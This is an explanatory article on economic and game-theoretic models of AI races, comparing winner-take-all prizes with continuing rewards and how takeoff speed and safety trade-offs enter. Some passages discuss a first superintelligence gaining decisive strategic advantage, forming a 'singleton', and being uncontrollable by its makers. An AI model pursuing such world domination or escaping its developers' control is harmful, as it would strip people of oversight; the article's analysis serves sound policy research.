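# Winner-take-all and continuous rewards in models of the AI race, and how takeoff speed enters

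## What a race model assumes about rewards

An AI race is a competition among companies or governments to develop advanced artificial intelligence before their rivals do, or to stay ahead of rivals who already have it. AI policy researchers study these races mainly because a developer that sees a rival close behind may cut corners on safety to move faster or perform better. Economists, political scientists and philosophers build race models to work out when that happens. A race model is a game in the economist's sense (each player's payoff depends on what all the players choose) in which competing developers decide how much safety to give up for speed or capability.

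In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", which means holding AI capability growth to the speed at which safety work advances. One obstacle is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). How much a firm should fear this depends on what the rival would gain, and modellers make different assumptions about that gain. Some assume that whoever crosses a threshold first wins a single decisive prize. Others assume an open-ended rivalry in which rewards continually depend on relative capability. The single prize is usually called "winner-take-all", but that label combines several assumptions that a modeller can make separately.

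### Takeoff, safety and equilibrium

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts weeks or months, and a gradual one lasts years. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures takeoff from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. In the scenario Gan uses, which comes from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, this takes 18 months at full speed, which falls between fast and gradual. The pace is uneven, with the first half of the distance on Gan's capability index taking about 15 months and the second half about three.

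A race model has to assume that safety reduces competitiveness, or nobody would have a reason to cut corners. In Gan's model, safety takes up computing power, since chips that run safety research cannot at the same time train a stronger model or serve customers. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) define a state's performance in the race as x − s, where x is its research capability and s is the safety level it chooses, between 0 and 1. If the state wins, it deploys the technology without disaster with probability s. Lowering s from 0.8 to 0.6 therefore raises performance by 0.2 and doubles the winner's risk of disaster, from 20% to 40%.

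A single probability of disaster is enough for a game played once. Models that run over time instead use a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Gan calculates that a hazard of 1% a month accumulates to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of a disaster within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the hazard is zero while the more capable firm stays at or below a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. If that firm goes above the threshold, both firms face a positive hazard, which can grow with its distance above the threshold.

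Race models use Nash equilibrium to predict what the players will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because whoever left would drink alone. A game can therefore have more than one equilibrium. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. Two developers may both prefer that both slow down, but racing at full speed is still an equilibrium if slowing down alone would only give the other the lead.

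### Three assumptions inside "winner-take-all"

Decisiveness is how much a small lead over its rival raises a developer's chance of winning or its share of the rewards. The prize gap is how much worse off a developer is when a rival succeeds safely than when it succeeds itself. The horizon is whether rewards come once, at the end of the competition, or continuously during it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep decisiveness and the prize gap apart in a single formula. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − η, where η (the authors call it enmity) is the prize gap and lies between 0 and 1. The expected payoff of state i against state j is then

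s_i × Pr(i wins) + (1 − η) × s_j × Pr(j wins).

Decisiveness, written m, appears inside the two probabilities and η appears outside them, so each can vary independently. If m is very large and η = 0.1, the better performer is sure to win, but losing matters little to the other. If m is close to zero and η = 1, everything depends on something like a coin toss. η can still take any value as m grows without limit, when the model becomes the one that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, in which the best performer wins for certain.

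Decisiveness (m) and the prize gap (η) are easy to confuse because they affect evenly matched developers in the same way. At a dead heat, a small gain in performance raises the chance of winning at a rate of m/4. If both developers have chosen the same safety level s, winning instead of losing is worth ηs. The incentive to increase performance is the product, mηs/4, so doubling m and halving η leaves it unchanged. An observer could not tell from the developers' haste whether m or η was high. The two have different effects when the developers are far apart. If m is large, a little extra performance barely raises the chance of winning for a developer that is far behind, however large η is.

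Roussel and colleagues make the same distinction under other names. They call the prize gap the winner's advantage, W, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W. Their technological uncertainty, σ, is the inverse of decisiveness. They first set W = 1 and compare σ = 0.1 with σ = 0.2, then return to σ = 0.1 and lower W to 0.7. By their formula, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses wins 82% of the time at σ = 0.1 and 68% at σ = 0.2, and the loser gets nothing in either case. When W is lowered, the 82% doesn't change, but the loser gets 0.3.

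The two models also differ on what a prize gap of 1 means. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state with η = 1 is indifferent between a rival's safe success and a disaster, since both are worth zero to it. Roussel and colleagues give disaster a separate cost C, which may exceed the whole value of winning, so a state with W = 1 would still much rather lose than see a catastrophe. How desperate a "winner-take-all" competitor is therefore depends on what the modeller assumes about disaster.

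A decisive contest does not have to leave the losers with nothing. In Gan's model, every lab that survives the takeoff keeps an enterprise value B, and the winner also receives a prize Π. The baseline sets Π at three times B, so the winner ends with 4B and each loser with B. Even if the contest were so decisive that the first lab to arrive was certain to win the prize, the losers would still keep B.

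The horizon, or when the race ends, is a separate choice from how the rewards are divided. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race with a finish line, where the competition ends and the rewards are fixed once one player deploys artificial general intelligence. The follower's market share, S, can still be anywhere between 0 and 1, and strict winner-take-all is the special case in which S is about zero. Setting S at 0.4 would give the follower 40% of the market without changing the event that ends the race.

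*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives each firm a flow payoff, a reward that arrives continuously, as profit does. If the firm's own capability is A and its rival's is B, the flow is e^(αA − βB), where α > β > 0. Profit therefore rises with the firm's own capability and falls with its rival's, and when both advance equally, both earn more. The payments continue unless a disaster ends them, and no firm ever wins the race. A firm that is behind can catch up later, but it does not recover the profit it missed in the meantime.

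A contest formula does not require a final prize. In the leading example in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the formula divides a flow of rewards between the firms, and each firm's share depends on how far both have developed the technology.

*A Theory of Rivalry* (Rasmusen, 1989), an unpublished paper on competition in general, combines both kinds of reward in one game. Two players fight for the lead over a fixed number of periods. Each period pays a benefit that depends on who is ahead, and a final "balloon" payment depends on who is ahead after the last period. The reward is a pure flow if the balloon is set to zero and a pure final prize if the periodic benefits are set to zero. Either kind of reward can go entirely to the leader. More recently, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with a prize of 4 in each round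 and 100 at the end.

Rasmusen also suggests that a final prize might arise if the lead freezes after the last period while the benefits keep flowing. If a player values next period's money at δ times this period's, this prize, or balloon, is worth δ/(1 − δ) times one period's benefit to the leader, which is nine periods' worth at δ = 0.9. The benefits are the same as before, but they become a final prize because nobody can take the lead away any more. Whether a proposed finish line in AI would create such a prize therefore depends on whether it would freeze the lead, not on how large the profits would be.

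### Two ways to count a lead

To give decisiveness a number, modellers use a contest success function, a formula that turns the competitors' efforts or arrival dates into chances of winning, or into shares of a prize. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the two standard ones. For a developer that puts in effort x against a rival's y, they are:

- the ratio form, x^m / (x^m + y^m)
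- the difference or logit form, e^(kx) / (e^(kx) + e^(ky))

Economists often call the ratio form the Tullock form, after Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking (the effort people put into winning favours such as a licence or a subsidy), although it had appeared in a model of advertising by 1958. Here m is the decisiveness. If the two efforts are 11 and 10, the leader's chance of winning is 11/21, or about 52%, at m = 1 and about 87% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance approaches 100%, and the contest becomes an auction in which the highest effort takes the prize and no one gets their effort back. As m falls towards zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort makes no difference.

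When m = 1, the contest can be read as a lottery. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, describes firms that run experiments in parallel, where the firm with the single best design wins the patent. If all experiments draw from the same distribution of luck, each is equally likely to produce the best design, so a firm with 11 experiments against a rival's 10 wins with probability 11/21. Luck matters less at higher values of m. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low when researchers must search a wide space of ideas for one that works, and high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one.

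In the difference form, k is the decisiveness, and the odds depend on the absolute gap between the two sides' efforts. They stay the same if both sides add the same amount, whereas in the ratio form they stay the same if both sides double their efforts. Stergios Skaperdas showed in 1996 that these invariance properties, together with some basic conditions on any contest, single out the two formulas. For efforts of 11 against 10, the difference form with k = 1.9 gives the leader the same 87% chance of winning as the ratio form with m = 20, but the two diverge quickly from there.

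| Efforts | Leader's chance, ratio form (m = 20) | Leader's chance, difference form (k = 1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 against 10 | 87% | 87% |
| 110 against 100 | 87% | over 99.99% |
| 111 against 110 | 55% | 87% |

Whether a ratio contest or a difference contest is the right choice depends on what the modeller is measuring. Jia and colleagues point out that a difference contest in the logarithm of effort is a ratio contest in effort. So if capability grows with the logarithm of computing power, a difference contest in capability and a ratio contest in computing power may describe the same race.

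It is easier to go wrong with units of time. Gan applies the difference form to arrival dates, so a month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by the same factor whether the takeoff lasts one year or five. Under a ratio form, the month would count for more in the shorter race, because 17 months against 18 is a lead of about 6%, while 59 against 60 is under 2%. The choice of formula can therefore build in or leave out a link between takeoff speed and decisiveness without any argument for doing so.

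The two forms also differ on whether both sides can hold back. Under the ratio form, a side that makes no effort is certain to lose to a rival that makes any. Hirshleifer showed that mutual inaction can then never be a Nash equilibrium, because if neither player is making an effort, the smallest effort raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. Under the difference form, a player who makes no effort keeps some chance, and mutual inaction can be an equilibrium if k is low enough. For a prize worth 100, with each unit of effort costing 1, it is an equilibrium at k = 0.04. The player who values the prize less may also give up while the other continues. In Hirshleifer's example, with the same k, one player values the prize at 400 and spends about 66, while the other values it at 100, spends nothing and keeps a 6.7% chance of winning.

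In these formulas, the closest equivalent to a mutual halt in AI development is zero effort by every player. A modeller who uses the ratio form with development effort as its only input rules out that outcome, unless something else in the model, such as a fixed risk from any development at all, deters the players.

Both standard forms also assume that somebody wins, because the two chances always add up to one. Roussel and colleagues use a difference form and describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But in their formula a higher σ only moves the odds towards an even split between the two states, and one of them still develops superintelligence. Jia and colleagues describe a variant that would fit that description better, with an extra constant in the denominator that leaves some probability of no winner.

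Hirshleifer allowed the output of either formula to be read as a chance of winning the whole prize or as a share of a divided one. The two are equivalent for a developer that cares only about its average reward, but quite different for anyone who fears ruin or thinks a small share would be enough to stay in business.

### The usual pairing

Writers who expect a fast takeoff usually assume a single decisive prize, while those who expect a gradual one usually assume continuing rewards. The intuition is that if AI goes from human-level research to far beyond it in a few weeks, a developer that starts slightly earlier may be too far ahead to catch before anyone can respond. If the same change takes years, rivals can copy the leader, customers can switch to a later model, and the lead can pass from one developer to another several times.

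Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states that anticipate rapid progress to believe that decisiveness is high, and they illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and it raised its spending drastically. The example gives only some support to a link between speed and decisiveness, because what had changed was confidence about how to build a bomb, which is only loosely connected to speed. It also gives no reason to think that the race had a finish line, since the competition continued after the United States had its bomb in 1945. The Americans tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviets followed in 1953. It remains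 to be tested whether a fast takeoff in AI would end the competition and whether a gradual one would keep it open.

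## The case for a single decisive prize

The argument for a single prize begins with the effect AI could have on AI research. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and described the first ultraintelligent machine as the last invention people would ever need to make.

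Good's argument gives a reason to expect AI progress to accelerate, but a race model also needs a reason why the acceleration should favour one developer over another. Eliezer Yudkowsky offered one in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which compares self-improvement to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average, the chain dies out after about 1,700 improvements, but if each leads to 1.0006, the chain can keep growing until something external limits it. Two projects could therefore be almost level, with one just below the threshold of one further improvement and the other just above it, and only the second would take off.

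A faster takeoff also means that the same lead in time gives a developer a larger advantage in capability over a rival, even when both are past the threshold. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one a month behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 6% more capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is twice as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 20 times as capable.

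### Decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) asks whether the frontrunner in such a takeoff would gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A lead of some months might be enough, because the first superintelligence could use the time to stop competing projects and establish what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a single decision-making authority over the whole world. If that is right, the runner-up would get only what the winner allows.

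The definition is hard to meet. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by Katja Grace (2014), participants disagreed about whether even the United States had met it in 1945. One thought that the Americans could have dominated the world by using their few atomic bombs on Soviet cities while building more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

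A private project would start much further back than the United States did. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still have only a modest fraction of world output after a 10,000-fold increase in productivity (about $10 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of the world economy at the time). Christiano nevertheless agreed with Bostrom that very fast change would probably give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. This could happen, for example, if the relative value of resources changed suddenly. If the capacity to do AI research went abruptly from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. Without rapid change, Christiano saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

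Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which a system's own work begins to contribute more to its improvement than the rest of the world does. Grace observed that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from outside the project, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the project. A small lead should therefore start to widen only after the crossover, and the argument for a single prize depends mostly on how fast progress is from then on.

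Leopold Aschenbrenner put the argument in military terms in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition defeated Iraq's army, the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and at that rate a lead of two or three years would matter at least as much as the coalition's did. In a rapid intelligence explosion, Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive, since it might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

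The finance researcher David Tan restates the argument in *The Suicide Region* (2025). He reasons that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will surpass all human researchers, so the first country or company to have it will improve its AI far faster than its rival can, leaving the second with effectively nothing. The argument also remains part of policy debate. In *The Race to What* (2026), Bauschard criticises Dario Amodei for asserting, more than demonstrating, that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

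The lasting advantage could also be economic. A RAND report models two economies competing over AGI to examine when economic feedback turns a temporary technological lead into a durable limit on the other side's ability to compete. The report warns that a government could overreact to a passing lead or fail to notice one that was about to become permanent.

Some of the people who expect the fastest takeoffs don't think there is a prize. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend. On the book's companion site, *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* concludes that it doesn't matter who wins the race, because everyone would die whoever won. The case for a single prize therefore requires believing both that the first superintelligence will overpower everything else and that its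 developer has a reasonable chance of controlling it.

For those who hold both beliefs, the decision to race looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, because it wins everything if the rival holds back and avoids losing everything if the rival races. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this reasoning to reject it, partly because its proponents may overestimate what the winner gets. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) likewise models a choice between seizing a first-mover advantage and avoiding the risks of acceleration. More detailed models try to work out how much safety a developer would give up, which a yes-or-no choice about racing leaves open.

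### Patent races

Gan traces current models of the AI race to economists' work on patent races, by Glenn Loury in 1979 and by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980. In Loury's model, each firm decides how much to spend on research, and spending more raises its chance of making the discovery each month. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. If one firm has a 3% chance each month and its only rival has 1%, the firm with the better chance will win about three-quarters of the time.

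In a patent race, the law makes the prize exclusive. A firm that invents the same drug a week late can't sell it, even if the drug works. No patent will give a single owner exclusive rights to superintelligence, so in an AI race the exclusivity has to come from the technology. In the AI argument, self-improvement and decisive strategic advantage make the prize exclusive, as the patent does in the economic argument.

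A single prize also does not always make competitors hurry. Tan describes a 2002 result by Helen Weeds in which firms compete for a winner-take-all patent. If they are uncertain enough about what the technology will be worth, both may delay, since waiting can keep them from sinking money into a failure. Weeds compared them to marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint. In these models, a failed project costs a firm only what it has invested. A failed AI project might also harm competitors that stayed out of it, in which case waiting would protect them much less.

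### A race decided by capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race with a single winner. Each of n teams has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. A team with capability 0.5 therefore beats one with capability 0.7 if its safety level is more than 0.2 lower. This model is the limiting case of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model in which the best performer is certain to win.

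Only the winner's precautions affect what happens next. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. These are the same payoffs as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, with e as the prize gap. Armstrong and colleagues mention that a team might hate its rivals enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win, which would put e above 1, but they leave that case out.

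Each team's capability is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Since a team can gain at most one point by cutting corners on safety, μ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 10, the teams' capabilities will usually be too far apart for safety to decide the winner. If μ is 0.1, almost any team can win by being a little less careful than the others.

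How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This is plausible because a laboratory may know its budget and staff very well without knowing how hard AI is to build or which approach will work.

Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level, s, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning a safe race instead of losing one is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the expected gain is ε × es/μ. The cost comes from the races that the team would have won anyway. It wins one race in n, and each of those wins is now riskier by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

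es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

If the formula gives a value above 1, the teams take complete precautions. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, s is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, s drops to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. Extra teams raise the risk here because each one is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous. The number of teams and the prize gap enter the formula only as a product, so doubling either has the same effect.

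Under the formula, every team chooses complete safety if e is no more than μ/n, even though the highest score always wins in this model. The danger therefore comes from combining a decisive contest with a large prize gap. People who argue from decisive strategic advantage expect both, since they think the leader will win outright and the others will be at the winner's mercy.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. In equilibrium it chooses

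s = x/(en − e + 1), or complete safety if x is at least en − e + 1.

Weaker teams take more risks, but the most capable team still always wins. With two teams and μ = e = 1, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger of two random teams has an average capability of 2/3, so the winner's average safety is 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 67%.

When all capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The most capable team wins again, but only if it leaves the second team no reason to undercut it. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going just below s − Δ. It would then win with an AI that is safe with probability s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader can raise its safety until these two are equal:

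s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e.

A leader that is 0.2 ahead can therefore maintain a safety level of only 0.2 when e = 1, and 0.4 when e = 0.5. If the lead is larger than e, the leader takes complete precautions. This agrees with Aschenbrenner's view that a lead provides a margin for safety. He argues that with a two-year lead the United States could spend six months on extra safety work, but with a two-month lead it would have no time to slow down. In the model, halving the prize gap improves safety as much as doubling the lead.

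The following table gives the risk of disaster with two teams under each assumption about information, using the paper's formulas.

| Importance of capability (μ) | Prize gap (e) | No information | Each team knows only its own capability | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The 0% risk in the second row is fragile because, with e = 0.5 and two teams, en equals μ, the highest value that still gives complete safety. A third team would lower s to 2/3 and raise the risk to 33%.

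Information makes the race more dangerous because it lets teams work out when caution is most likely to lose them the prize. A team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close will reduce safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, although *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that the result holds only when the contest is highly decisive.

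Whether public or private knowledge is worse depends on μ and e. In the second row, public knowledge lowers the risk because a quarter of the time the leader is more than 0.5 ahead and can be completely safe. A team that knows only its own capability would need a capability of 1.5 to choose complete safety, and with μ = 1 no team has it. When μ is large, private knowledge is safer, because the winner then takes risks only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak, whereas with public knowledge it takes risks whenever the top two teams are close in capability.

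Private knowledge can also reverse the effect of extra competitors. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. At μ = 6, it lowers the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%, because five teams are more likely to include one strong enough to win without taking chances.

The authors suggest narrowing the prize gap, for example by building trust, sharing technology or setting up joint projects. They also suggest steering research towards approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage. But their model leaves out time. A team's precautions affect its score but not the date when AI arrives, so a race that everyone runs slowly looks the same in the model as one that everyone runs fast.

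### Racing for a prize of negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models when AGI arrives. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first and brings AGI sooner, while safety lowers the risk that AGI causes an existential catastrophe. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI arrives earlier and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

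The model has a critical market size, in practice a number of firms, below which a firm that reaches AGI can expect to be better off. With more firms than that, the risk is so high that reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner. Firms race anyway because, as Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

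Some invented numbers show how this can be rational. Suppose that safe AGI is worth 4 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, and that doom is a loss of 10 for every firm. If the risk of doom is 20%, the winner's expected payoff is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10, or 1.2. If more firms join and the risk rises to 30%, that payoff falls to −0.2, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one of five equal firms leaves while the other four carry on and the risk stays at 30%, the firm that leaves has an expected loss of 3. Staying gives it a one-in-five chance of the prize, which reduces the expected loss to 2.44, so each firm stays in the race even though all of them would like to cancel it.

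This could explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions of dollars on AI. They could be sincere about both. They may also want regulation for selfish reasons, because a rule that binds every firm removes the pressure to match less careful rivals. The authors find that even without a rule, a single firm can sometimes help by convincingly committing to move more cautiously. Its competitors then slow down too, and all the firms may be better off.

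The critical market size also matters for policies that restrict computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical size, it can also reduce the risk of doom once AGI arrives, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above that size it increases the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry, and Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

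Adding competitors can make a single-prize race safer. Polborn (2025), in *Competitively irresponsible*, starts from the American and German atomic bomb projects of 1942, when whichever country got the bomb first would probably have had a decisive advantage in the war. All the players in this model end up equally reckless, even if they value the prize differently, and only the player with the most reckless preferences determines which levels of recklessness can be an equilibrium. Having two competitors instead of one creates the danger, but adding more makes them less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote the AGI model, in which more firms make matters worse. So even with a single prize, the best number of competitors depends on how a model connects one player's effort to the common risk.

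### The suicide region

Tan's paper, which has also carried the title *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concentrates on the last decision in the race, whether to deploy AGI now or let the other side go first. There are two players. Deployment costs the leader I and ends the game. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader gets the rest. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

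- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both. A player that compares leading with following can therefore ignore it, however large D is. Leading is better than following once V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)π),

which Tan calls the preemption threshold. A player that compared deployment with a world in which nobody deploys would have to count the catastrophe, and would wait until V exceeded

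(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π),

the survival threshold. The "suicide region" is the range of values between the two, where each player would deploy to prevent the other from doing so, even though it expects to lose by deploying.

For example, suppose I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 200, and the follower gets none of the prize. The preemption threshold is then 12.5 and the survival threshold is 62.5. If AGI is worth 50, the leader's expected loss is 10 and the follower's is 40, so both players want to lead. Doubling D to 400 raises the survival threshold to 112.5 but does not change the preemption threshold. A worse catastrophe therefore makes the suicide region larger without making anyone more careful. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

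Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive if its opponent also refrains, so it has a stronger reason to wait when war would be more destructive. In the AGI model, waiting does not protect a player, because the other player deploys instead.

That last assumption is a strong one, because elsewhere in the model π rises with the time available for safety research: π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is that time and λ is the rate at which researchers learn. (Here e is the mathematical constant, not the prize gap.) At λ = 0.4 a year, AGI is about 80% likely to be safe after four years and 91% after six. If one player's restraint persuaded the other to wait the extra two years, each player's expected loss from catastrophe would fall from about 40 to 18. The comparison between leader and follower leaves out this benefit, because it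 assumes that AGI is deployed at the same moment and with the same risk whoever deploys it.

The pressure is even greater if each player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a player believes its AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. By its own estimate, going first reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 0.1 × 200 = 20, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Since deployment costs only 10, the player would go first even if AGI had no economic value. Here D does affect the decision, but in the wrong direction, because players who fear catastrophe more are keener to deploy.

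Tan sets S near zero based on Good and Bostrom's argument that the first AGI will leave everyone else too far behind to matter. The model itself does not produce this result. With I, π and D unchanged, the thresholds vary with S as follows.

| Follower's share (S) | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 83.3 |
| 0.4 | 62.5 | 104.2 |
| 0.444 | 112.5 | 112.5 |

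Setting S at zero makes the preemption threshold as low as possible, so the players start deploying when AGI is worth little more than it costs. It also guarantees a suicide region whenever there is any risk of catastrophe, because the survival threshold then exceeds the preemption threshold by (1 − π)D/π. With a positive S, a small enough risk creates no such region. The preemption threshold doesn't depend on D, the size of the catastrophe, at S = 0.25 or at S = 0, because the players share the catastrophe equally in both cases.

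Sharing the prize helps by reducing the loss from coming second. At S = 0.5 the follower gets as much as the leader without paying for deployment, so nobody has a reason to go first. In the example, a share of about 44% is enough to eliminate the suicide region. Smaller shares are less effective. Raising S from 0 to 0.25 moves the region upwards but also widens it slightly, from 50 to about 58, because a leader that has to give away a quarter of the value needs a more valuable AGI to break even.

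Tan suggests that a "windfall clause", an advance commitment to share the profits from AGI, could provide the follower's share. The share that closes the region is (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D), which approaches one half as the expected catastrophe grows relative to the cost of deployment. If the catastrophe is as bad as Tan fears, the winner would have to promise the follower almost half of the profits.

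## The case for continuing rewards and no finish line

People who expect continuing rewards start from the way most technology develops. Many firms make many small improvements, each improvement pays as soon as somebody can use it, and the firm in second place still has something to sell. The economist Robin Hanson defended this picture against Yudkowsky in 2008, in blog posts that later became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.)

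Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which develops a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It keeps the best versions to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even traveling through time to see modern computers would have helped the team much, because a good tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

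If AI is like that, UberTool's secrecy would hold it back. A developer would have to let other people use its systems to learn how to improve them. This would bring in money at every step, but also show rivals what works.

Hanson also listed what determines how far the best firm in an industry gets ahead of the others. The larger these gaps tend to be, the more competitors should worry that the current round of competition will be their last. Gaps are large when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when winning once makes it easier to win again, and small when firms buy from one another, information leaks, or each firm can find its own niche. The form of life we belong to seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth. Farming and industry left much more room for latecomers, which Hanson thought was mainly because information had become leakier.

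Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought this did much to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson replied that he couldn't see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools. Yudkowsky also said that competitors share more information when they expect smooth payoffs than when each hopes to be first to a single large prize. If so, belief in such a prize could help create one, because developers who expect it will keep their discoveries to themselves, making the leader harder to copy.

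By 2019 Hanson was asking how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that the most-cited papers in any academic field receive only a small fraction of the field's citations, and that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. He counted AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a lump, but no bigger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. The locomotives are better evidence than the citations, which measure how researchers credit an idea and are a poor measure of the advantage it would give a firm that kept it secret. In *How lumpy AI services?*, Hanson (2019) also recalled that Marx and Engels expected one monopolist to dominate each industry, and these monopolists to merge into a few firms that ran everything.

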